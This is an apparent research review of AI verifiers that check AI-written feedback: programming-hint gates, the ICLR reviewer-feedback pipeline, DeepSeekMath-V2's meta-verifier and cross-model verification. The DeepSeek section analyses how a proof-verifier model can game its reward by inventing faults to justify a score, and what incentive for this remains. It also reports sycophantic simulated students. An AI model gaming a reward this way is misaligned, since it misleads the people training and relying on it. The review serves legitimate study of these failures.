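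| Gate, up to three attempts | 18 good, 1 bad | 20.5 good, 0.5 bad | 21 good, 1 bad | 59.5 good, 2.5 bad |
| Gate with GPT-4 as the student, up to three attempts | 19.5 good, 3.5 bad | 21.5 good, 1.5 bad | 27 good, 2 bad | 68 good, 7 bad |

On data analysis, the full gate withheld seven good hints and one bad one, so it would be worth using only if a bad hint did more than seven times as much harm as a good hint does good. On basic algorithms, it withheld 2.5 good hints and 3.5 bad ones, which makes it worth using even if a bad hint does slightly less harm than a good one does good. The results differed mainly because GPT-4's hints were wrong 18% of the time on algorithms and only 7% on data analysis. There were so few bad hints, however, that rating one or two of them differently would change these ratios a lot.

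The one-attempt row roughly shows how well the gate separates good hints from bad. If the first attempts were as good as the hints in the ungated test, the gate rejected about 71% of the bad hints but also about 41% of the good ones, a high rate of false alarms. Without the extra attempts, it would have withheld 29 good hints along with 6 bad ones.

The extra attempts recovered 18 good hints and apparently let through no more bad ones. This was partly luck, because each repeated check gives faulty feedback another chance to pass, as with the feedback on professional skills. If GPT-4 wrote a bad hint on every attempt, a check that stops 71% of bad hints would let one through within three attempts in about 64% of cases. Each attempt also takes ten repairs by GPT-4, one call for the explanation and hint, and 20 repairs by GPT-3.5, so three attempts at a difficult program can use 93 model outputs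 without giving the student a hint.

The comparison with unaided students matters more than the exact thresholds. Phung and colleagues tested a simpler rule, n₂ ≥ n₁, without the 0.50 and 0.25 thresholds. It delivered about 64.5 good hints and 3.5 bad ones, so adding the thresholds blocked five good hints along with one bad one. When they dropped n₁ and required only that half the simulated students succeed, precision on basic algorithms fell to 87%. On regular expressions, that rule passed a hint for every program, and precision was no higher than without a gate.

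### Why a stronger student made a worse gate

With GPT-4 as the tutor, precision on basic algorithms was 94.7% when GPT-3.5 played the student, 84.8% when GPT-4 did, and 82% with no gate. Phung and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 tended to repair the program even when the explanation was wrong. If it succeeds nine times out of ten regardless of the explanation, n₁ and n₂ are both 9, which satisfies the rule, so the gate passes wrong explanations as well as correct ones.

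Conversely, if the student model is too weak to repair the program even with a correct explanation, the gate rejects everything. The simulated student is most informative when it usually fails alone and usually succeeds with good help. Which model does this depends on the task. A model that suits algorithm problems may be too strong for simpler exercises and too weak for data analysis.

Choosing a smaller model may not be enough to simulate a student realistically. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (Do, Sonkar and Sachan, 2026) tested seven models playing students who had made a particular mistake. Each simulated student then received a comment about that mistake, received a comment about a different mistake, or was told only that the answer was wrong. A realistic student should benefit most from the comment about its own mistake. On arithmetic problems, Llama 3.1 8B corrected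 its answer 73%, 68% and 59% of the time, respectively. For Qwen3-4B, the smallest model, the rates were 94%, 93% and 92%.

At Llama's rates, about six in ten simulated students would succeed after hearing only that they were wrong, and about seven in ten would succeed after either comment. Both comments would pass the gate, although one addresses a mistake the student didn't make. Asking the models to consider whether the comment was relevant barely helped. Fine-tuning on examples of students who resist irrelevant comments worked much better, widening the gap between the relevant comment and the average of the other two by up to 56 points.

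*Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) calls the underlying difficulty the "competence paradox": a model that has learned to solve a problem keeps that ability even when prompted to act like a beginner. GPT-3.5 worked fairly well as a simulated student because it actually lacked some of the knowledge needed. As models improve, it gets harder to find one that struggles with introductory exercises but can still follow an explanation.

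### Simulated learners compared with real ones

A simpler simulated-student gate would ask a model how a student would rate a comment and withhold comments with low predicted ratings. *How Well Can LLMs Simulate Real Learner Evaluations of Educational Feedback?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2026) provides data for judging this idea. The study tested how well six models could predict students' ratings of AI feedback. The 321 students, from high schools in Japan, had rated feedback on their own answers to biology questions, using six criteria such as ease of understanding.

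The better models predicted fairly well which kinds of feedback students liked on average. GPT-5's rank correlation with the students' average ratings was 0.64, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship, although the smallest model's was only 0.06. But a gate has to judge one comment for one student, and correlations for individual ratings were mostly around 0.1. Showing the models six earlier ratings by the same student helped, raising the best result to 0.48. Descriptions of the students' personalities had inconsistent effects on predictions of the average ratings, raising one Gemini model's correlation from 0.43 to 0.71 and lowering another's from 0.53 to 0.10.

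The models also overrated long, detailed feedback. In 65 cases, GPT-5's rating differed from the students' by at least one point on the three-point scale, and it was always higher. Nearly half of these cases involved feedback written to cover everything the student needed to know. A test based on such ratings would tend to pass the comments that overwhelm people. Some models' justifications cited agreement with the teacher's explanation, although the models' input included no such explanation.

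These results are stronger evidence against asking for simulated opinions than against counting successful repairs. Phung and colleagues' test checks whether the program works after the repair, so a model's preference for detail can't directly affect the count. But detailed feedback makes repairs easier, and a student may not want or need that detail.

Some of the same researchers later compared expert and student opinions of hints in a real course. In *Bridging Gaps Between Student and Expert Evaluations of AI-Generated Programming Hints* (Phung, Wu and colleagues, 2025), students who had asked for help rated 139 hints. Two experts rated the same hints on the four criteria from the earlier experiment.

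| | Experts: good | Experts: bad |
|---|---|---|
| Student: helpful | 68 | 11 |
| Student: unhelpful | 37 | 23 |

On these figures, a perfect gate, which passed every hint the experts approved and no others, would raise the share of hints that students found helpful from 57% to 65%. It would block 23 unhelpful hints and 11 helpful ones. So 95% precision by the experts' standard doesn't mean that students would find 95% of the delivered hints helpful.

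In one case, a student's program loaded a single spreadsheet when the task was to combine all of them. The experts approved a hint about whether the file path was right. But the student had already written that the problem was how to merge the sheets when one file contained only a single sheet. A simulated student given only the program doesn't have this information. With the student's description added to its prompt, GPT-4 produced a hint about the single sheet.

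*Plan More, Debug Less* (Phung, Choi and colleagues, 2025) tested debugging hints in a course with 102 students. As in the earlier experiment, the system gave GPT-4 the program's output and a repaired version, but it had no simulated student to screen the hints. Experts rated 76% of the 139 hints as good, compared with 93% for data analysis in the earlier experiment. Screening would therefore have had a larger share of bad hints to catch in the course.

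Simulators trained on records of real learners may be a better basis for a gate. In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built one for each of 60 learners of chess, English writing or mathematics. In chess, the simulators predicted the player's actual move 51% of the time, compared with 23% for GPT-5.4 playing the same role. After reading a tutor's guidance, they switched to the recommended move 91% of the time, compared with 72% for GPT-5.4. However, the guidance in this test always pointed towards the right answer, so a simulator that followed any advice would have scored well. A gate needs a simulated student that improves only after good advice, and testing for this would require irrelevant or false comments like those Do and colleagues used.

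Even so, human experts rated a chess tutor trained with rewards from one of the trained simulators above a tutor trained with a GPT-5.4 simulator.

### A critic for comments on peer reviews

Scientific reviews can't be run against a set of tests, so the organisers of ICLR, a machine learning conference, used a chain of language models to improve the conference's reviews in 2025. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, which commented on vague criticism, questions that the submitted paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. The learners here were the human reviewers, who could revise their reviews or ignore the comments.

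Claude 3.5 Sonnet filled five roles:

- Two actors separately read the paper and the review and drafted comments.
- An aggregator merged the two lists and removed duplicates.
- A critic checked every quotation and factual claim against the paper, corrected or deleted wrong comments, and deleted those that were trivial or merely praised the reviewer.
- A formatter arranged the rest in pairs, with the reviewer's words followed by the comment on them.

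The critic is the verifier agent. It can rewrite a comment, delete it or leave it unchanged, so it has the option that the Judge in the logic studies lacked. But it uses the same model as the actors and receives the same paper and review, so it differs from them only in its instructions.

Following those instructions requires fine distinctions. The actors' prompt includes a sample comment asking a reviewer to explain a complaint about limited novelty that was made without a reason. The critic's prompt gives an almost identical comment as an example of what to delete, because in that case the reviewer had already said that the method just combined two known techniques. The critic therefore has to judge whether the reviewer's reason is enough.

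After the formatter, the feedback must pass four automated reliability tests before it reaches the reviewer. They check that a comment does more than praise the reviewer, that it addresses the reviewer instead of the paper's authors, that it adds something to what the reviewer wrote, and that the format is right. If the feedback fails, the whole pipeline runs again. If it fails a second time, the reviewer gets no feedback.

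None of the four tests checks whether a comment is true. Thakkar and colleagues credit them with reducing the risk of invented content, but only the critic's instructions address that risk directly. The tests cover narrow, visible faults, as does the check for second-person wording in the feedback on professional skills.

The researchers randomly selected 22,467 reviews for feedback, and 18,946 received it. Another 2,692 needed none according to the system, and 829 got none because their feedback failed the tests twice. The tests therefore blocked about 4% of the feedback the pipeline produced, or about 3,000 comments at the average of 3.7 per review. The study doesn't include human ratings of these comments, so we don't know how many were bad. A single faulty comment could apparently block all the feedback on a review, so the tests may have discarded many good comments.

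The system was also cautious before testing its feedback. It rarely told reviewers that the paper already answered their question, because the prompt allowed this only when the model was certain and could quote the passage. Such comments could be useful. When one reviewer asked about performance on Llama, the system pointed to a table with results for Llama 2, and the reviewer changed the question to ask about Llama 3 with a particular dataset.

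### What reviewers did with the feedback

Of the reviewers who received feedback, 26.6% updated their reviews, compared with 9.4% in the control group. This comparison slightly overstates the effect because it leaves out the selected reviews that got no feedback, most of which were already well written. If the reviewers who wrote those made no changes, 22.4% of the whole selected group updated, still 13 points more than in the control group. With over 20,000 reviews in each group, chance can't explain the difference.

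Reviews selected for feedback grew by 21 words on average and control reviews by 7. Reviewers who updated after receiving feedback added 80 words on average. Control reviewers who updated must have added roughly 55 to 75, if those who didn't update added two words or fewer. Feedback therefore seems to have persuaded more people to revise without making each revision much longer.

Thakkar and colleagues used a language model to count how many suggestions reviewers adopted, and it agreed with human labels on 92% of a test sample. It counted 12,222 adopted suggestions, about two-thirds of the suggestions sent to reviewers who updated their reviews but fewer than one in five of all suggestions sent. Reviewers who received fewer suggestions adopted a larger share of them. This may be a reason to let a critic delete minor comments, though reviews that received few comments may also have been easier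 to fix.

In a blind comparison, two AI researchers preferred the revised review to the original in 89 of 100 cases. Zou and Thakkar, in *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality*, summarise this as an improvement in 89% of cases. But the sample included only reviews whose writers had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions, so it shows that reviewers who took most of the advice usually improved their reviews. It doesn't describe the typical review, which didn't change. The revised versions were also usually longer, and Thakkar and colleagues cite earlier research in which longer reviews got higher ratings partly because of their length.

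The effects on later stages were small. Authors' replies to selected reviews were 6% longer, and reviewers' answers to those replies were 5.5% longer. The acceptance rate was 32.3% for papers with at least one selected review and 30.8% for the others, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?*, surveyed 51 of the reviewers and interviewed nine. On a scale from 1 to 7, the reviewers rated the feedback 4.5 for relevance, slightly but significantly above neutral, and 3.9 for being constructive, not significantly different from neutral. In this sample 57% had updated their reviews, more than twice the rate in the trial, so the survey probably reached people who were more receptive to the feedback than most.

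Some reviewers who hadn't revised said the suggestions were redundant or only about wording. One said the system had missed the action their review already recommended and suggested adding others that weren't helpful. The critic had instructions to remove feedback with these faults but evidently missed some. More experienced reviewers were less likely to revise, perhaps because their reviews needed less revision or they trusted the system less.

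### The comparison the trial did not make

In the ICLR trial, every comment that reached a reviewer had gone through the critic and the reliability tests, and the control group received no feedback. The results are good evidence that the whole pipeline led more reviewers to revise, but they don't show whether the critic improved the feedback or whether two actors were better than one.

Thakkar and colleagues say that, in their preliminary tests, a single model couldn't both write good feedback and format it correctly. They give no figures, and a short program or a second model call that doesn't critique the feedback might fix the formatting. They also refined the prompts on 50 weak reviews until the system did well on all of them, so results on those reviews can't show how much the critic adds on new ones.

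The trial had 18,946 recipients, enough to test the critic's effect. If half had received the aggregator's list without the critic's changes, the researchers could have detected a difference of about two percentage points in the share of reviewers who updated their reviews. Experts would also have needed to rate the comments that the critic deleted or rewrote, since reviewers can't respond to a good suggestion that they never receive.

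## Training a mathematical model: checking the checker's complaints

The critic in the ICLR pipeline was told to delete false comments but hadn't been trained to recognise them. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek trained a model for this job in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. The learner in their system is another AI model, which writes mathematical proofs. The second check seems to have removed most of the invented faults from the feedback, but it didn't make the scores more accurate.

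### Feedback as a training signal

DeepSeek used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task, each attempt receives a number called a reward, and training makes high-reward attempts more common. When a problem has a numerical answer, a program can set the reward by comparing the model's answer with the correct one. This doesn't work for the many proofs that have no final number, and it can reward wrong reasoning that reaches the right number.

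DeepSeek trained a proof verifier, a language model that reads a problem and a proof, lists the faults it finds, and scores the proof. A complete and rigorous proof scores 1, one with sound overall logic but minor errors or omissions scores 0.5, and one with a fatal error or a serious gap scores 0. The proof verifier works without a reference solution. Despite its name, it is the teacher agent, because it writes the first feedback on the work. Its score is the reward for the prover, the model that writes the proofs.

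To train the proof verifier, the researchers collected 17,503 competition problems, generated proofs with an earlier DeepSeek model, and had mathematicians score a sample. If s is the experts' score and s′ is the proof verifier's, the first version of its reward was

reward = R_format × R_score, where R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

R_format is 1 if the output has the required layout and 0 otherwise. A proof verifier that gives 0.5 to a proof the experts scored 0 therefore receives a reward of 0.5.

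This reward does not depend on the list of faults. On a sound proof, inventing a fault usually lowers the reward, because the proof verifier also gives the proof too low a score. But on a flawed proof, the verifier can earn the full reward by giving the right score and inventing faults to justify it. A prover that revises its proof to fix those invented faults could rewrite a sound step and leave the real error in place.

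### A second check on the complaints

The verifier agent in this system is the meta-verifier. It reads the problem, the proof and the proof verifier's analysis, and checks whether each alleged fault exists and whether the faults justify the score. It rates the analysis 0 if all the alleged faults are unreasonable and 0.5 if only some are. If they are all reasonable, the rating is 1, or 0.5 if the score doesn't fit the faults or the analysis contains other slips. Mathematicians rated a set of analyses on this scale, and DeepSeek trained the meta-verifier to match their ratings. The proof verifier's reward then became

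reward = R_format × R_score × R_meta

where R_meta is the meta-verifier's rating. *OmniVerifier-M1* (2026) has since added the same kind of term to the training of a model that checks images.

A flawed proof in *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows the difference between the two rewards. The task is to prove that the circle has the shortest perimeter of all smooth closed curves around a given area. The proof shows that any shortest curve must be a circle and concludes that the circle is shortest, but it never shows that a shortest curve exists. The same reasoning would make 1 the largest whole number, because every larger whole number has a square bigger than itself and so can't be the largest. The experts marked this gap as fatal. They also noted a harmless mix-up over a sign convention in an earlier step.

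This proof has a fatal error, so it should score 0 on DeepSeek's scale. The table shows what six possible analyses of it would earn if the meta-verifier followed its rules.

| Faults reported | Score given | Reward without the check | Meta-verifier's rating | Reward with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The missing existence proof | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only an invented fault | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The missing existence proof and an invented fault | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
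| Only the sign mix-up | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Only the sign mix-up | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The first version of the reward scores the top four analyses equally, although two of them miss the fatal gap. The second gives full marks only to the analysis that finds the gap and adds nothing false.

In the last row, the meta-verifier gives a perfect rating to an analysis that overlooks every error. Its prompt requires it to accept any analysis that reports no faults, even when the proof has obvious errors, so only R_score penalises missed errors.

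The new reward also leaves the proof verifier some incentive to invent faults. Suppose it can detect that a proof deserves a score of 0 but can't find the error. Reporting no faults earns a reward of 0. Inventing one earns 0 if the meta-verifier catches it and 1 if it doesn't, so inventing a fault can raise the reward but never lower it. The incentive is weaker for a proof that deserves 0.5. Reporting no faults then earns 0.5, so inventing one raises the expected reward only if the meta-verifier misses it more than half the time.

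### Better analyses, the same scoring accuracy

On proofs held back from training, the average rating of the proof verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed as accurate as before. An average of 0.85 means that 15% to 30% of the analyses were flawed, depending on how many got 0 and how many got 0.5. At 0.96, the range is 4% to 8%.

These ratings come from the meta-verifier, and the proof verifier was trained to get high ratings from it. Some of the improvement may therefore come from false complaints that the meta-verifier fails to detect. Fresh ratings from the mathematicians would have settled this. The proof verifier could also have raised its average rating by complaining less, since an analysis without complaints gets a good rating. But that would probably have made its scores less accurate, and their accuracy did not fall.

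Because scoring accuracy stayed the same, the better analyses did little for the part of the prover's reward that depends only on the proof's score. They could help more when the prover revises a proof or assesses its own work. Shao and colleagues noticed that a prover asked to judge its own proof tended to declare it correct even when the proof verifier easily found flaws. So they had the prover write a self-analysis after each proof and rewarded both:

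reward = R_format × (0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × R_score × R_meta)

A prover that presents a worthless proof as correct gets a reward of 0. If it gives the proof a score of 0 and lists the proof's real faults, it gets a reward of 0.24. The meta-verification term makes it harder for the prover to get that 0.24 by inventing faults.

Using a lot of computation, the finished system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the main school-level competition. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. Shao and colleagues don't report results for a version trained without meta-verification, so we don't know how much the second check contributed.

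### Faults that nobody listed

DeepSeek handles missed faults by repeating the verification. To label a new proof for training, the system produces n separate analyses. It then runs m meta-verifications on each analysis that reports a fault and accepts the analysis if most of them support it. If at least k of the analyses with the lowest score are accepted, the proof gets that score. If no analysis reporting a fault is accepted, the proof gets a score of 1. The remaining proofs go to human experts or are left out. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely. Shao and colleagues say the labels agreed well with expert judgment but give no figures.

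An example with invented rates shows why repeated analysis needs a second check. Suppose a single analysis finds a certain fault 30% of the time. Eight analyses will find it at least once 94% of the time. But if each analysis also has a 5% chance of raising a false complaint about a sound proof, eight of them will raise at least one 34% of the time. If five meta-verifications, each right 80% of the time, then decide each complaint by majority, false complaints survive for only about 2% of sound proofs, and the system still catches the real fault 93% of the time.

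This optimistically assumes that the errors are independent. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) checked 100 research papers whose authors had later corrected a mistake. After eight rounds of checking with GPT-5.4 mini, about 40% of the known errors remained undetected. If a model can't identify why a step is wrong, running the check again may not help.

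Repeating the analyses and checks also takes a lot of computation. In the invented example, one proof could need up to 48 model calls, 8 for the analyses and up to 40 for the checks. DeepSeek doesn't report the values of n, m and k it used. For the hardest problems, its system began with 64 proofs and analyzed each one 64 times, for a total of 4,096 analyses before the first revision. It then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 verifications. Shao and colleagues don't describe any meta-verification at this stage.

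### A meta-verifier that knows the answer

DeepSeek's meta-verifier can't penalise a missed fault because it has no list of the proof's faults. Kong and colleagues gave theirs experts' notes on the errors. Their VerifierBench, part of AdvancedMathBench, contains 888 AI-written proofs in university mathematics. For each flawed proof, experts marked the first fatal error and any smaller, recoverable errors before it. They read past the first mistake because it may be harmless, as in the circle proof, where the sign mix-up comes before the fatal gap.

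The benchmark gives a verifier 1 point for finding all the errors the experts marked without any significant false complaints. It gives 0.75 for finding the fatal error but missing smaller ones or adding a few minor false complaints, and 0.5 for rejecting a flawed proof without finding its fatal error. A wrong verdict gets 0. A complaint counts as false if it concerns a step the experts didn't mark or gives the wrong reason.

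GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting rejected 73% of the flawed proofs but scored 55% when its reasons were also graded. With these point values, it may have missed the fatal error in as many as half of the proofs it correctly rejected. Across the 11 models tested, scores dropped by an average of 12 percentage points. So models often reject a flawed proof for a bad or incomplete reason, which DeepSeek's first reward would have reinforced.

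GPT-5.5 also rejected 95 valid proofs. In 94 of these cases it was too strict, such as by treating a conventional omission or unusual notation as a serious error. Checking only whether the alleged fault exists would let many of these complaints through, but checking whether the fault justifies the score could catch them.

Kong and colleagues also trained a verifier with the benchmark's points as its reward. It correctly rejected 72.1% of flawed proofs, compared with 67.3% when the reward depended on the verdict alone, and it accepted about as many valid ones. In DeepSeek's experiment, checking the complaints hadn't improved the verdicts. The results may differ because a meta-verifier with the experts' notes can reward the verifier for finding the right fault. But Kong and colleagues tested only 94 proofs, so their gain is four or five proofs at most.

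### A recipe that drops the check when solving problems

*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes an NVIDIA system that scored 30 out of 42 at the 2026 IMO, one point above the gold-medal cutoff. It combines three versions of the Nemotron 3 Ultra model. One learned from 414,890 worked examples, of which 52,016 were meta-verifications, which check the checker's complaints. Another learned by reinforcement learning with a reward based on DeepSeek's, but without the self-analysis term. The system doesn't check the complaints when it solves problems.

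Instead, two of the models each judge every proof eight times, and the system accepts a proof only if all 16 judgments give it full marks. If no proof passes, the models revise up to 16 of the best ones, using up to eight critiques of each.

The researchers tested this panel on 300 proofs from practice problems, treating the verdict of three models from other companies as the truth. The panel accepted 25 proofs, of which 23 were correct. It rejected 81% of the correct proofs, or about 100 of 123. Moshkov and colleagues tolerate these rejections because accepting a wrong proof ends the search, while a rejected proof stays in the pool. The models can then revise it, or the system can submit it if it finds nothing better.

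One of the two wrong proofs relied on an invalid symmetry argument, and a counterexample refuted its answer. The proof got full marks in all 16 judgments and in eight more from the third model. A meta-verifier wouldn't have helped, because there was no complaint to check.

NVIDIA's choice is weak evidence against a second check at use time, because the paper doesn't report trying one. The paper also doesn't show that the check helped in training, because it has no comparison without the 52,016 examples. The choice makes sense for a search in which false complaints mostly cause delay, but another round means 192 revised proofs and 3,072 judgments, and false critiques may send the revisions in the wrong direction.

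The panel's results also suggest that a second check could help when a proof fails because of only one or two of the 16 judgments. About 27 correct proofs and 28 wrong ones failed this way. If a meta-verifier dismissed the objections to 80% of these correct proofs and 10% of these wrong ones, the system would accept about 45 correct proofs instead of 23, and about 5 wrong ones instead of 2. Its precision would fall from 92% to 90%.

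### Second checks at use time

Other researchers have checked complaints while solving or judging problems. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) describes a system with an optional step that removes false complaints before the prover revises its proof. The system solved five of the six IMO problems with each of three models, but Huang and Yang didn't measure how much this step helped.

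Barkallah and colleagues built a system that splits a proof into self-contained pieces and checks each one. Another model call, the calibrator, then decides which of the resulting complaints are real errors in the original proof. When they removed the calibrator and tested the system on 200 competition proofs, it had a worse trade-off between finding errors and raising false complaints.

Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, studied a setting where false complaints do more harm than in NVIDIA's search. An AI system produces many candidate solutions, few are valid, and human experts have time to read only some of them. If the system wrongly rejects a valid solution, no expert will see it. In their method, OSVerify, one stage searches for errors in the whole solution and then in smaller and smaller parts. A validator then judges each proposed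 error to be unreal, minor or serious, and the solution is rejected if any error is serious.

The baseline was a vote among repeated judgments of the whole solution. The table shows the share of invalid solutions each method rejected when it was allowed to reject at most 5% of valid ones. All figures are for gpt-oss-120b, a fairly weak model chosen to simulate the situation where problems are too hard for a model to handle reliably.

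| Problem set | Voting | OSVerify | OSVerify with a trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 | 38% | 70% | 90% |
| H2V | 69% | 85% | 83% |
| FirstProof-Eval | 36% | 58% | 62% |

OSVerify also searches for errors more thoroughly than voting does, so the validator can't be credited with the whole gain. The last two columns are a cleaner comparison, since training changed only the validator. Training made a large difference on Putnam100, a small one on FirstProof-Eval, which contains research-level problems, and almost none on H2V. On Putnam100, when OSVerify had to accept every valid solution, it rejected none of the invalid solutions with the untrained validator and 86% with the trained one.

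Nie and colleagues think the method works because judging a specific complaint is easier than judging a whole solution. On FirstProof-Eval, they measured how well the model's judgments separated good from bad, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.68 when judging whole solutions and 0.90 when judging proposed errors. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because some of the proposed errors may have been easy to dismiss.

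## Does the verifier need to be a different model?

In the logic tutors, AutoFeedback and the ICLR review system, the same model wrote the comments and checked them under a different role prompt. This is the simplest pipeline to build, but the verifier probably shares the teacher agent's misunderstandings. Experiments on question answering suggest that a verifier from another model family usually catches more mistakes. But using a different model isn't enough, because most verifiers approve too much of what they check, whichever model wrote it.

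### Early attempts at self-checking

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked models to review their own answers without outside information. GPT-4's score on school arithmetic fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review (the drop that Reitich re-examined) and to 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's score on commonsense questions fell from 75.8% to 38.1%. Earlier studies had reported gains, but some had used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising, and another had given the model fuller instructions for the review than for the first attempt. When Huang and colleagues put those instructions in the first prompt, the model scored 81.8% before the review and 75.1% after it. Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2024), in *Small Language Models Need Strong Verifiers to Self-Correct Reasoning*, treated deciding whether to revise and making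 the revision as separate steps. They trained two small models to critique and correct wrong answers. The trained models beat the originals by an average of 14.6% when GPT-4 decided which answers needed correction, but they struggled when a verifier built from the same small model decided.

Since then, developers have trained models specifically for checking. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that small models trained this way judged their own solutions much more accurately and could also judge another model's. Reasoning models, which write out long deliberations before answering, now do much of their checking within those deliberations. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) found that an extra self-correction step improves these models only a little and takes a lot of time.

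### What a verifier adds

Lu and colleagues varied how the model that wrote a solution was related to the model that verified it. They used 37 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. The nine sets of problems covered mathematics, commonsense, factual knowledge and three kinds of generated puzzle, including Sudoku. Each verifier read a problem and a proposed solution, reasoned step by step and judged whether the solution was correct, without seeing the right answer.

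Lu and colleagues compare verifiers by verifier gain instead of by the verifier's own accuracy. Verifier gain is the verifier's precision (the share of the solutions it accepts that are right) minus the solver's accuracy. Two equally accurate verifiers can have different gains. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 problems correctly. Verifier A accepts 57 of the right solutions and 24 of the wrong ones, while verifier B accepts 42 right ones and 9 wrong ones. Both give the correct verdict 73 times, but A's precision is 70% and B's is 82%, so A's gain is 10 points and B's is 22. B also accepts fewer solutions, so the solver needs about two attempts per accepted solution with B, compared with 1.2 with A.

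The researchers tested this estimate by pairing each of 12 models with every model in the group, including itself, and giving the solver up to ten attempts to produce an accepted solution. Verifier gain predicted the actual improvement, and did so better with ten attempts than with three.

### Checking oneself, one's family and others

The main comparison used 21 models from four families, all post-trained to follow instructions and reason through problems. On average, gains were smallest when a model checked its own output, slightly larger when it checked another model in its family, and largest when it checked a model from a different family.

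Models that were better at solving problems did not gain more from checking their own solutions. They accepted more wrong solutions both from themselves and from their own model family, but slightly fewer from other families. Post-training had a similar effect. It raised accuracy by about 8% for the Qwen2.5 models and about 35% for the Qwen3 models. Both groups became worse at catching their own mistakes but better at checking other families' solutions, and this improvement was larger in Qwen3.

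One explanation is that strong models have already caught the mistakes they can recognise. Phrases such as "let me check" or "wait" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama3 and Qwen2.5. A phrase count is a crude measure, since a model can write "wait" without checking anything, but the difference is large.

Arithmetic also explains part of the pattern, because a verifier's gain can't exceed the share of solutions that were wrong to begin with. If verifier A kept the same acceptance rates but checked a model that was right 90% of the time, its gain would fall from 10 points to about 3. When a strong model checks itself, the solver is always strong, while its average over other families includes many weak solvers.

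This ceiling doesn't explain why strong models accept more of their own wrong solutions. But Zhou and colleagues found that strong models' mistakes are also harder for other verifiers to spot, so strong models could accept more of their own mistakes without being biased towards their own work.

"Family" is also a loose category in this study, because its DeepSeek models are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on the output of its larger R1 model. A model with a different brand name therefore doesn't necessarily reason differently.

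### Shared mistakes

Lu and colleagues propose that verifiers are more likely to accept solutions that resemble their own reasoning, and so miss the kinds of mistakes they would make themselves. To test this similarity bias, they measured how similar two models' solutions were in wording and content, and compared that similarity with the verifier's verdicts. Verifiers accepted wrong solutions more often when the two models were more alike. Among pairs from different model families, verifier gain also fell as similarity rose. A second measure, based on how predictable the solver's text was to the verifier, showed the same pattern.

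*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) separated a verifier's bias towards its own mistakes from how hard those mistakes are to spot. Six fairly small models answered questions about medical images. Each then judged wrong answers from all six, without being told which model had written them. The analysis controlled for how lenient each verifier was in general and how easy each model's mistakes were to miss.

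All six verifiers were still more likely to accept a wrong answer if they had produced it themselves, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times higher. At those ratios, a verifier that accepted 60% of other models' wrong answers would accept 78% to 93% of comparable wrong answers of its own.

A shared misunderstanding may explain this better than a preference for familiar prose. When the models answered the questions again without seeing their earlier answers, 79% of the wrong answers were the same as the original mistake or compatible with it. Some of these repeats could be coincidence, because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer. But if a model misreads the image the same way each time, telling it to act as a strict critic won't give it the missing information.

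### From solutions to feedback

These experiments test whether a model can judge solutions, not comments on them. Lu and colleagues even prompted the verifier to act as a teacher evaluating a student's answer, which is closer to the teacher agent's job than to the verifier agent's. The results don't show whether a second model can judge if a hint reveals too much or if praise is deserved.

The diagnosis should carry over to AI feedback. If a teacher agent misunderstands a rule of logic and approves a student's misuse of it, a copy of that agent without the full derivation may well approve the comment for the same reason. The results by subject probably carry over too. Verification helped most with mathematics and logic puzzles, where checking can be easier than solving, and less with factual questions, where the verifier needs the same knowledge as the solver. For example, a biology tutor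 that doesn't know why dye spreads faster in hot water can't easily check another tutor's explanation.

In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) tested verifiers on actual feedback. Fourteen models commented on 366 incorrect Python programs by high-school students, then validated one another's comments. Human experts labelled nearly 6,000 comments from six of the models and found about 7.5% invalid, mostly because the comments made incorrect suggestions or described code that wasn't there. Most validators accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but caught fewer than 25% of the invalid ones.

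The table shows how three checks would perform if each filtered 100 comments with the same share of invalid ones. The top row uses the limits of 96% and 25%, so it slightly overstates how well the typical validator catches mistakes.

| Check | Valid comments withheld | Invalid comments withheld | Precision afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical single validator | 3.7 of 92.5 | 1.9 of 7.5 | 94.0% |
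| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15.0 of 92.5 | 4.0 of 7.5 | 95.7% |
| Four or more of 14 validators object | 4.2 of 92.5 | 2.3 of 7.5 | 94.5% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid comments, but it would withhold nearly four valid ones for each invalid one. A majority vote of the 14 models caught only 19% of the invalid comments. Letting any four models block a comment worked better, but it still caught only 31% and took 14 model calls. Jain and colleagues also chose the threshold of four using the human labels.

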